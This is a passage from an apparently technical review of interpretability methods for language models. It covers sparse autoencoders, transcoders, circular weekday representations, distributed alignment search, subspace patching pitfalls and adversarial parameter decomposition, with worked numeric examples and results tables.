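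In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. Scores were close to chance for a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. A random network still gives the word "small" the same starting vector each time, and later layers preserve enough of that vector for a latent to detect it, so "fires on the word *small*" is an accurate description of the latent.

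The latents did differ in other ways. Those from the trained models, but not those from the random models, became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score does not show that an SAE has found learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

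Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version kept its random decoder directions throughout training, another kept its random encoder directions, and a third could move its decoder directions only slightly from their random starting points. These versions did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
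| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting labelled concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Trained latents may still be better than random ones. The third version allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8 with the starting direction r. If f is a true feature direction at right angles to r, the SAE could learn 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, a substantial move towards the feature. In the two versions that restricted the decoder, the encoder could also learn freely when each latent should be active. But the experiment does show that an SAE can score well on these tests even when its directions are quite far from the right ones.

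In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known directions, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including nested dictionaries, recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

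Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, even when the data consist of sparse directions. But TopK's success shows that the method can work. The test also used random directions, which real features probably are not, and it had no hierarchy of general and specific features that nested dictionaries could use.

### What the latents leave out

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the output of their 4,096-latent SAE, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. Both figures are measured against a low baseline, in which every activation is set to zero. In the replication, replacing the activations with their averages was enough to keep 25% of the improvement.

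Increasing the size of a dictionary reduces its reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, going from 768 latents to 98,304 reduced the mean squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14. Some of the remaining error could come from rare features and from activations that the sparsity penalty has made too small. Some might come from structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions, which a larger dictionary of this kind wouldn't remove. Attribution graphs represent all of this error with error nodes, so if an important path runs through one, that part of the mechanism is unexplained.

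### A second model that gives the same answers

The main objection to treating latents as parts of the network is that they belong to a second model, which researchers fitted to the network. An SAE reconstructs activations that occur in the network, so the objection concerns how it divides them up. The objection goes further for a transcoder, which replaces the network's computation with its own.

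A transcoder can reproduce an MLP block's outputs without recovering the block's neurons. Suppose a block has two inputs, a and b, which are always 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second. A transcoder could learn the latents ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) and add them, which gives the same output for all four possible inputs. Training would favour these latents over the neurons because at most one latent is ever active, whereas both neurons are active when a and b are both 1.

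This transcoder would have no error and two clear latents, "a without b" and "b without a". But the network computes neither, because its neurons depend only on the sum of a and b and so respond identically to both cases. The network and the transcoder differ on an input outside the training data. If a and b are both 0.5, the network outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

Cross-layer transcoders may also skip steps that the network actually takes, because their latents can write directly to much later layers. Problems like these are one reason some researchers divide up the network's own weights instead. But the objection does not apply equally to every latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder latents closely match a single neuron, so these latents describe something the network already has.

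Bricken and colleagues had a related worry that a very powerful algorithm might extract information from the activations that the network itself couldn't access. They preferred an SAE partly because its encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer. If an SAE can detect a feature, a later layer probably could too, though it might not actually do so.

Showing that the network uses a direction requires showing that later computation depends on it, which may not be true even for an accurate latent. In the replication, the MLP layer had 2,048 neurons but wrote to a residual stream of only 512 dimensions. Three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space therefore couldn't affect the output, yet the SAE used a good part of its capacity to reconstruct them. An SAE trained on the MLP layer's output, or a transcoder, avoids this problem, but later layers may still not use some of what the MLP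 layer writes.

Steering is better evidence than reconstruction, because it shows that later layers respond to a direction. Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge by fixing a single latent at ten times its maximum activation. But an activation that high puts the network in a state it would never normally reach. And SAEs with random parts did as well as ordinary ones at targeted edits, so a direction can change behaviour without being the one the network uses.

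Small interventions within the direction's normal range of strength would give more convincing evidence. They should change the output as the latent's label predicts, including on kinds of text that the researchers did not use to choose the label. They should also have a greater effect than interventions on nearby directions, such as the latent's counterpart from another seed. The latent for Arabic script meets part of this standard, since ablating it at its normal strength had the expected effect and a second network had a very similar latent. It is reasonable to think that the network uses that direction, or one close to it. For most latents in a large dictionary, nobody has compared the effect with that of nearby directions. If several nearby directions worked equally well, the part would be the subspace that contains them, and the choice of one direction within it would come from the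 SAE.

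## Are some parts subspaces of several dimensions?

If several nearby directions work equally well, the network may be using the whole subspace that contains them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features can't be divided into single directions. Their main example is the days of the week, whose activation vectors in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order.

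### Seven days on a circle

Suppose Monday is at an angle of 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and each later day is another 360/7 degrees (about 51.4) further round. Each day then has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | −0.901 | 0.434 |
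| Friday | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 0.623 | −0.782 |

The first coordinate is 0.623 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell them apart. The second happens to differ for all seven days, but it puts them in a scrambled order. Moving on by one day raises it by 0.782 from Monday and lowers it by 0.541 from Wednesday. With both coordinates, adding n days is the same operation whatever the starting day, a rotation by θ = n × 51.4 degrees:

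new first = first × cos θ − second × sin θ

new second = first × sin θ + second × cos θ

For two days after Tuesday, this gives (−0.901, 0.434), which is Thursday. Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so a network that added days this way would need the plane as a unit.

A curve also makes it easy to pick out a single value. If the days lay along a straight line, a weighted sum with a threshold could pick out all the days after Wednesday, but not Wednesday alone. On the circle, a weighted sum along a day's own direction is 1 for that day and at most 0.623 for any other, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates it. This may be one reason networks bend representations of quantities that could fit on a line. In 2025, for example, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model uses a curved representation to count the characters in a line of text.

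### Irreducible features

Any two features can be put side by side and called one two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for the real ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into pieces a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The pieces are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
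- The feature is a mixture, in which b is exactly zero on some share of the inputs. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction, since a dog has only one breed.

A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. The weekday circle can't be split in the first way, into two independent coordinates. If those coordinates had m and n possible values, the seven days would fill an m × n grid. Because seven is prime, the grid would have to be a single line, but the days lie on a circle.

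The second condition is harder to apply because any two days lie on some line, so seven separate points count as a mixture if the condition is read literally. Engels and colleagues therefore measure the largest share of the data that falls in a narrow band around any line. This share is two-sevenths (29%) for seven exact points and at least 50% for two features that are never active together. By this measure, irreducibility is a matter of degree, and a circle with days only at seven points is less irreducible than one filled in all the way round.

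To search for such features, the team used SAEs. Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE tends to represent a circle with many latents that point to different places around it, rather than with two that together locate each point. The team therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the team found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two tests. The team could interpret few other groups, and couldn't tell whether few such features exist or the method misses them.

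### Replacing the day

Later layers might not use the circle. GPT-2 has one but solves only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solves 31 and Llama 3 8B solves 29, and both do well on the same task with months.

In these two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the activations at the day's name lay on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position in the plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activation did. So the position in the plane was nearly enough by itself to determine which day later layers used to compute the answer. When the team moved the activation to other points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle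 around the circle.

At layer 8, where the team had fitted both planes, the plane found with the SAE also worked, though slightly less well than the one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, but the directly fitted plane had almost no effect. This suggests that the group of latents had captured something more stable than a fit to one layer's activations.

### Distributed alignment search

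Engels and colleagues already knew that they were looking for a circle. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which requires a hypothesis about the steps of the computation but not about the shape of the representation. The hypothesis names an intermediate variable, such as the month in a question, and DAS learns which subspace carries it.

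Suppose the network has the activation vector h on one prompt and s on another. R is a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles, which span the candidate subspace. The patch is

h′ = h + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀh)

This replaces h's component in the subspace with s's and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If h comes from "two months after April" and s from "six months after October", swapping only the month should make the network answer "December", two months after October. Training adjusts R but not the network, to make the outputs match such predictions as often as possible. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

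In Geiger and colleagues' introductory example, two units hold two true-or-false inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs, like the earlier units that mixed brightness and size. Patching a single unit to change one input can give the wrong answer, but patching the right direction gives the correct one.

In this example each variable needs only one dimension. In a large network the researcher has to try several values of k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns the size of the subspace.

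### How Llama adds days

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to test whether Llama 3.1 8B adds days, months and hours by rotating a circle. They found that it uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

DAS located the question's month at the end of the prompt, just before layer 18's MLP block, with an accuracy above 95%. Just after that block, the accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, and DAS could locate the answer instead. But the team couldn't reliably find a circle of months or days at that position until layers 22 to 25, so the circle seems to appear after the addition.

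The team then patched activations from one task into another. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and patches into month questions worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Patching from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Patches of this second kind gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

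The model represents the sum itself on several circles, with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. The number 14 shares a position with 4 and 24 on the circle of period 10, and with 4, 9 and 19 on the circle of period 5. The 28 neurons mentioned earlier in connection with transcoders do much of the computation that places the sum on these circles. They form one cluster for each period, and the vectors that a cluster writes add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum's position on that circle. Zeroing all 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

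These results are compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who changed which day was represented before the model had done any arithmetic. The model can get the day named in a question from the circle without using the circle to add. Rotation is a mathematically correct way to add days, but Llama 3.1 8B doesn't use it. Mistral 7B might still use it, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model.

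### A ring or seven spokes

The model may not even represent the day as a continuous circle, since researchers observe only seven clusters of activations and draw the curve through them. If the curve is part of the representation, points between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to times between the two days. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

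*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues steered the activation in equal steps around a ring fitted at layer 2. Each step had a small effect on later layers near a day of the week and a large effect between days, so the model's response changed in seven jumps. Earlier work had found that naturally occurring activations often lie in such insensitive regions, though they say it isn't certain that insensitivity is a reliable sign that an activation occurs naturally.

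They also looked for something that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while steering by the same amount in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore seems to have its own direction.

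When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre, not into the gaps between days. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After the team subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

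Other researchers had reported in 2026 that steering around the ring changes a model's behaviour smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also got a smooth response when they steered near the output, where few layers remain to sharpen it. This is good evidence that the weekday ring is seven states in a plane. It is weaker evidence about colours or character counts, because weekdays are themselves discrete.

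The seven spokes resemble the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Each day could have its own direction, and the days can share a plane with little interference because two of them are rarely active at the same position in a text. Gupta and colleagues also cite work that traces circular arrangements to correlations in the training text. Those correlations could explain the calendar order even if no later layer uses the angle to calculate.

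### Dormant pathways

Both DAS and the work on circles rely on patching, and a patch can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal goes through h₃. The first unit also holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is zero on every input.

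The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out h₃. When x is 1, h is (1, 0, 1), and we can patch along v from a run where x is 5. The two vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the input. But patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1, because h₁ is disconnected from the output and the dormant unit h₂ is 0 in both runs. Patching along v changes the output because it adds part of the difference in h₁ to h₂.

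MLP blocks offer plenty of room for this. In the smallest GPT-2, as in the SAE replication described earlier, at least three-quarters of the dimensions of a block's activations can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that tells the model which of two names came first in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave milk to", where the answer is "Mary". They trained one direction in an MLP block and another in the residual stream:

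| Patch | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the activation along the MLP direction had a much larger effect than replacing the MLP's entire activation, and most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues doubt that the block contains two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, because they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP block between two components that share a signal. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

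*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and regards such cases as facts about distributed representations. Its main argument is that even h₃, the obviously correct direction in the toy network, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

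That figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define the patch with a unit vector, and rescaling the remainder to unit length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, which restores the full output of 5. But the remainder of the misleading direction v rescales to the same vector, so it passes the test too. The test therefore can't distinguish faithful from misleading directions in this network, where only one direction affects the output. Makelov and colleagues grant that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can make v the faithful direction. The same rotation isn't available in GPT-2, because its architecture separates the MLP block from the residual stream.

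Wu and colleagues also object that switching 4.2% of answers means the search in the MLP found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters when several components contribute to one signal. The model's preference for an answer can shrink by half without the answer changing, so the shift in preference and the share of answers switched can disagree and both be correct. Both groups found a good direction in the residual stream, which Wu and colleagues reproduced with about 70% accuracy.

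In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction on a single pair of facts. With so little data, DAS can find a direction that only forces one answer, so Wu and colleagues insist on training with many examples and testing on others. It is also useful to compare a subspace's effect with that of the whole component, since a much larger effect from the subspace is suspect. The weekday plane does well on this comparison because its effect nearly matched that of the whole layer.

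### Subspaces without a hypothesis

DAS can find only variables that someone has already hypothesized. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to divide the whole activation space without a hypothesis. They start from the idea that many properties are mutually exclusive; for example, if the previous word is "the", it isn't any other word. Such properties can share a subspace with little interference, while properties that occur together need orthogonal directions.

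In a toy network like those Elhage and colleagues studied, Huang and Hahn split 40 features into two groups and allowed at most one feature per group to be active at a time. The network represented the groups in two exactly perpendicular subspaces of its 12-dimensional space, and superposition occurred only within each subspace.

To find such subspaces from activations alone, the method rotates the space, divides the coordinates into blocks, and finds each activation's nearest neighbour within each block. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the distances between neighbours. Neighbours are closer when a block contains only one group, because the points then lie along a few lines instead of spreading over all the combinations of two groups. When two blocks still share a lot of information, the method merges them.

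Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information from known circuits in GPT-2, patching one block at a time. They scored how concentrated the effects were across blocks, from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for a single block. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, that alternative did better on two of the five tests before correcting for block size. They also report separate subspaces in a model with 2 billion parameters for routing knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training.

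If this structure is common, it would make localization under superposition easier. Interference would mostly be between values of the same variable, such as Monday and Thursday, and removing one variable's subspace would leave the others intact. But each perpendicular subspace needs its own dimensions, which limits the number of variables. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it could hold at most 768 variables, even if each took only one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose a looser version in which subspaces can overlap slightly. This makes room for many more of them but allows interference between variables again.

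### Fillers and roles

Subspaces could also keep track of which word plays which role in a sentence. Smolensky's tensor products do this by giving each role its own subspace, and McCoy and colleagues looked for them in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20b. They fitted the formula

W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

to a network's activation vectors. The sum in brackets is Smolensky's, and W and b stretch, turn and shift it. The team then gave the formula's vector to the rest of the network in place of the original. If the output stays the same, the formula has captured what later steps need. It reports that behaviour changed little, in tasks that included arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

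Like an SAE, the formula is a second model, and the researchers choose the roles, so a close fit alone would be weak evidence. But they also edited the pairings for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", removing the one between "clever" and the role of subject's adjective and adding one between "clever" and the role of object's adjective. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

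McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This favours the subspace as the unit, because the same transformation applies to every word that can fill the role. If the network instead had unrelated directions for "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object", with no separate roles or fillers, there would be no way to predict the missing direction from the others.

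### Subspace, curve or bundle

A variable such as "the day in the question" is what the network represents, so the part must be whatever carries that variable. The remaining candidates are the subspace and the curve within it. A subspace includes points that activations never reach. A fitted curve excludes most of these, but includes unobserved points between the observed ones. For the weekdays, the evidence favours treating the seven regions that activations occupy as the parts, and the plane is mainly a convenient way to describe where they are. The case for treating a plane as one part is stronger if later steps use both of its coordinates together, as with the number circles in Llama, where a cluster's output is an angle.

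A subspace found with DAS may also combine several smaller parts. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to answer "yes" if two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. They found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with perfect accuracy, and couldn't break these down into representations of the individual items. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace for "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal", also with perfect accuracy. But they could break this one down into a representation of each word. The patch had moved both words' representations together, so the network may not have represented entailment there at all.

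Statistics and interventions can disagree about whether a subspace is one part or a bundle of several. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the best subspaces for days and months had eight dimensions, the most they tried, although a circle needs only two. These subspaces contain several number circles. A sum's position on the circle of period 10 fixes both its position on the circle of period 5 and whether it is even, so these pieces are far from independent and the first condition of Engels and colleagues would not separate them. Yet different neurons compute them. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons for odd and even, the model's answers about months blurred towards neighbouring months of the wrong parity. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition uses only statistics, and in this case the neurons give a better reason for dividing the subspace.

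## Can the weights be divided into parts?

Feucht and colleagues could tell Llama's number circles apart because different neurons compute them. This suggests looking for parts in the computation that produces the activations. The weights determine that computation, and parameter decomposition tries to write them as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input.

All the weights of a network together form one long vector, and there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore set four requirements for parameter components:

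- The components add up to the network's weights.
- As few components as possible matter to the output on any one input.
- The components that don't matter on an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as one component. The third is the least obvious and does most of the work.

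### Removal in any combination

A weaker rule would be to remove all the unimportant components at once and check that the output stays the same. Suppose a network's output on some input is 10, with component A contributing +3, component B contributing −3, and the rest contributing 10. Removing A and B together leaves the output at 10, so the weaker rule would let us call both unimportant. But removing only A gives 7, removing only B gives 13, and removing half of A gives 8.5. The network uses both components on this input, but their effects cancel. Under the stricter rule, both count as important.

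The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose a network adds two numbers, so its weights are (1, 1), and it only ever receives three inputs. We can make up one component for each:

| Input | Correct output | Component made for this input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) |

These components add up to (3, 1), so we add a leftover component of (−2, 0) to bring the total to (1, 1). We declare the leftover component unimportant on every input. Each input then needs only one component to produce exactly the right output. The natural decomposition, into (1, 0) and (0, 1), looks worse because the third input needs both components.

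The made-up decomposition passes if we remove all the unimportant components together, or if we keep them all, since the components then add up to the original weights. It fails if we remove only some of them. On the input (1, 0), for example, keeping the component made for (1, 1) gives an output of 1 + 2 = 3. The natural decomposition doesn't have this problem, because its component for (0, 1) contributes nothing on that input, however much of it we keep.

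Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general case, in which every training input gets its own component. The result is a lookup table that anyone could construct without examining the network, and it would give no information about new inputs. It also breaks their rule for combining explanations of different inputs. Under that rule, if one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set does so on a second, both sets together should still give the right output on each.

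The component (2, 0), like the "blue square" latent described earlier, seems simpler because it replaces two units with one. The third requirement removes this advantage because the extra component interferes on other inputs.

### From attributions to adversaries

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025, in the same paper as the network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Attributions are gradient-based estimates of how much each component contributes to an output. Each component was a full set of weights, so storing 1,000 components took as much memory as 1,000 copies of the network.

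Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published a stochastic version that needed much less memory. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each reading one direction and writing another. It also removes subcomponents by random amounts instead of relying on attributions. Both methods were mainly used on toy models whose correct decomposition researchers already knew. In the 100-function network, for example, parameter decomposition finds 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one for each input.

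Local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses gradients instead of removing components. It looks for directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed to explain how changing the weights would affect the loss on any one input. However, gradients describe only the effects of small changes to the weights, and removing a component can be a large change.

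The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), develops the stochastic version. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training pushes Δ towards zero and always treats it as unimportant.

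A second network estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every position in the text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. The altered weights replace the originals, and training penalises any change in the model's predictions, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Another penalty pushes the importances down, so that few subcomponents count as needed.

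The stochastic version chose r at random, which can miss serious failures when there are thousands of subcomponents. If a network had 1,000 pairs of subcomponents, with one member of each pair contributing +3 to the output and the other −3, random values of r would typically shift the output by about 40. Removing only the negative members would shift it by 3,000. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this step, an adversary could make the decomposed model's predictions worse than random.

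VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that are important too often. Without it, two unrelated operations that write the same direction can share one subcomponent, because splitting them would not reduce the number of subcomponents in use on any input. The penalty is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s), where s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, so it grows slightly faster than s. With a constant of 1, one subcomponent with a total of 8 has a penalty of 25.4, while two with totals of 4 each have a combined penalty of 18.6, so training now favours splitting the operations.

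### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were in use after training. On average, about 205 of these mattered at each position in the text.

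The table compares the model's prediction loss with that of the decomposition without Δ. Lower loss is better. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached the decomposition's loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
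| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents add up to very nearly the original weights. The selection of important ones is less accurate than the small differences in loss suggest, because the model's loss fell only from 3.02 to 2.71 over the last 92% of its training. Other methods may do no better, though. When researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE, the resulting model performed about as well as one given 10% of the training, but such comparisons depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

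The network that estimates importance is another reason for caution. It has eight layers, each far wider than the model's, so it probably has several times as many weights as the model. But it only determines which subcomponents are kept. The predictions are still computed with the model's own architecture and pieces of its weights, whereas a transcoder substitutes a different function.

The subcomponents were also fairly easy to interpret. In one test, a language model was given several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to find the odd one out. When very low importances were excluded, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents.

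### One behaviour, several attention heads

Neurons exist only in the MLP blocks, and transcoders were designed for those blocks too. VPD treats attention matrices like any others, and the subcomponents it finds can extend across all the heads in a layer. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, most query and key subcomponents did, and none was confined to a single head. (A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one.)

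One behaviour in this layer was attention to the last few tokens. The team traced it to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are both important at over 96% of positions and interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Researchers would usually attribute this behaviour to one "previous token head", and the layer has an obvious candidate. However, removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, and removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect of this kind. This is good evidence that the behaviour comes from a definite part of the layer other than a head.

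Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of them but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is". Two key subcomponents respond to those words, and when neither is active, the query has little to match. The matching is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The team measures activation and importance separately because, as in this example, a subcomponent can be strongly active without affecting the output.

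### Six subcomponents or 150

The rule about removal matters when researchers look for the circuit behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for a circuit using the weaker rule, removing everything outside it at once. They found a circuit of just six subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895.

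Four of these six subcomponents seem to carry information about the princess's gender forward to the word "lost", and the other two seem to respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. However, when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six did not include whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. The six also did better than the whole model, which is suspicious.

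When the team searched again with an adversary, the circuit had 150 subcomponents. Even this circuit wasn't fully robust, since the probability fell to 0.443 in the worst case the adversary found. The more faithful circuit is also much harder to understand, and the team did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. The problem probably affects other circuits too. Arora and colleagues also removed everything else at once when they tested the faithfulness of their circuits of about 200 neurons, so their test could not have detected this kind of failure.

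The team also tried to edit the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output direction so that the model would finish with "o", for a surprised face. This worked, but a conventional method that trains a small addition to the same matrix on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The team had also chosen this task because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to handle only emoticons. Still, the edit had the effect they predicted, which is some evidence that they understood the subcomponent.

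### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP blocks at once. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But this test puts transcoders at a disadvantage, because they are usually trained on each layer's output, while VPD is trained on the model's final predictions.

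When the team trained transcoders on final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The new transcoders had a different weakness, which depended on the inputs they received. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that the earlier transcoders have already altered. The table shows how much the loss increased:

| Method | Original activations | Altered activations |
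| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on altered activations had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original MLP blocks don't do. VPD did not beat the best transcoders in either column, but its performance was stable across the two, as one would expect if it uses pieces of the model's own computation.

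By one measure, VPD also avoids feature splitting. Across an eightfold range in the number of available subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This counts only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, so it is lower than the 9,972 above.) Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

Although the count is steady, the subcomponents VPD finds vary across random seeds. The most similar output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, and the most similar input directions 0.52. Transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training, but 0.44, slightly below VPD, when trained on final predictions.

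### How much removal is too much?

VPD's third requirement holds only approximately. The more steps the adversary takes, the more damage it finds:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

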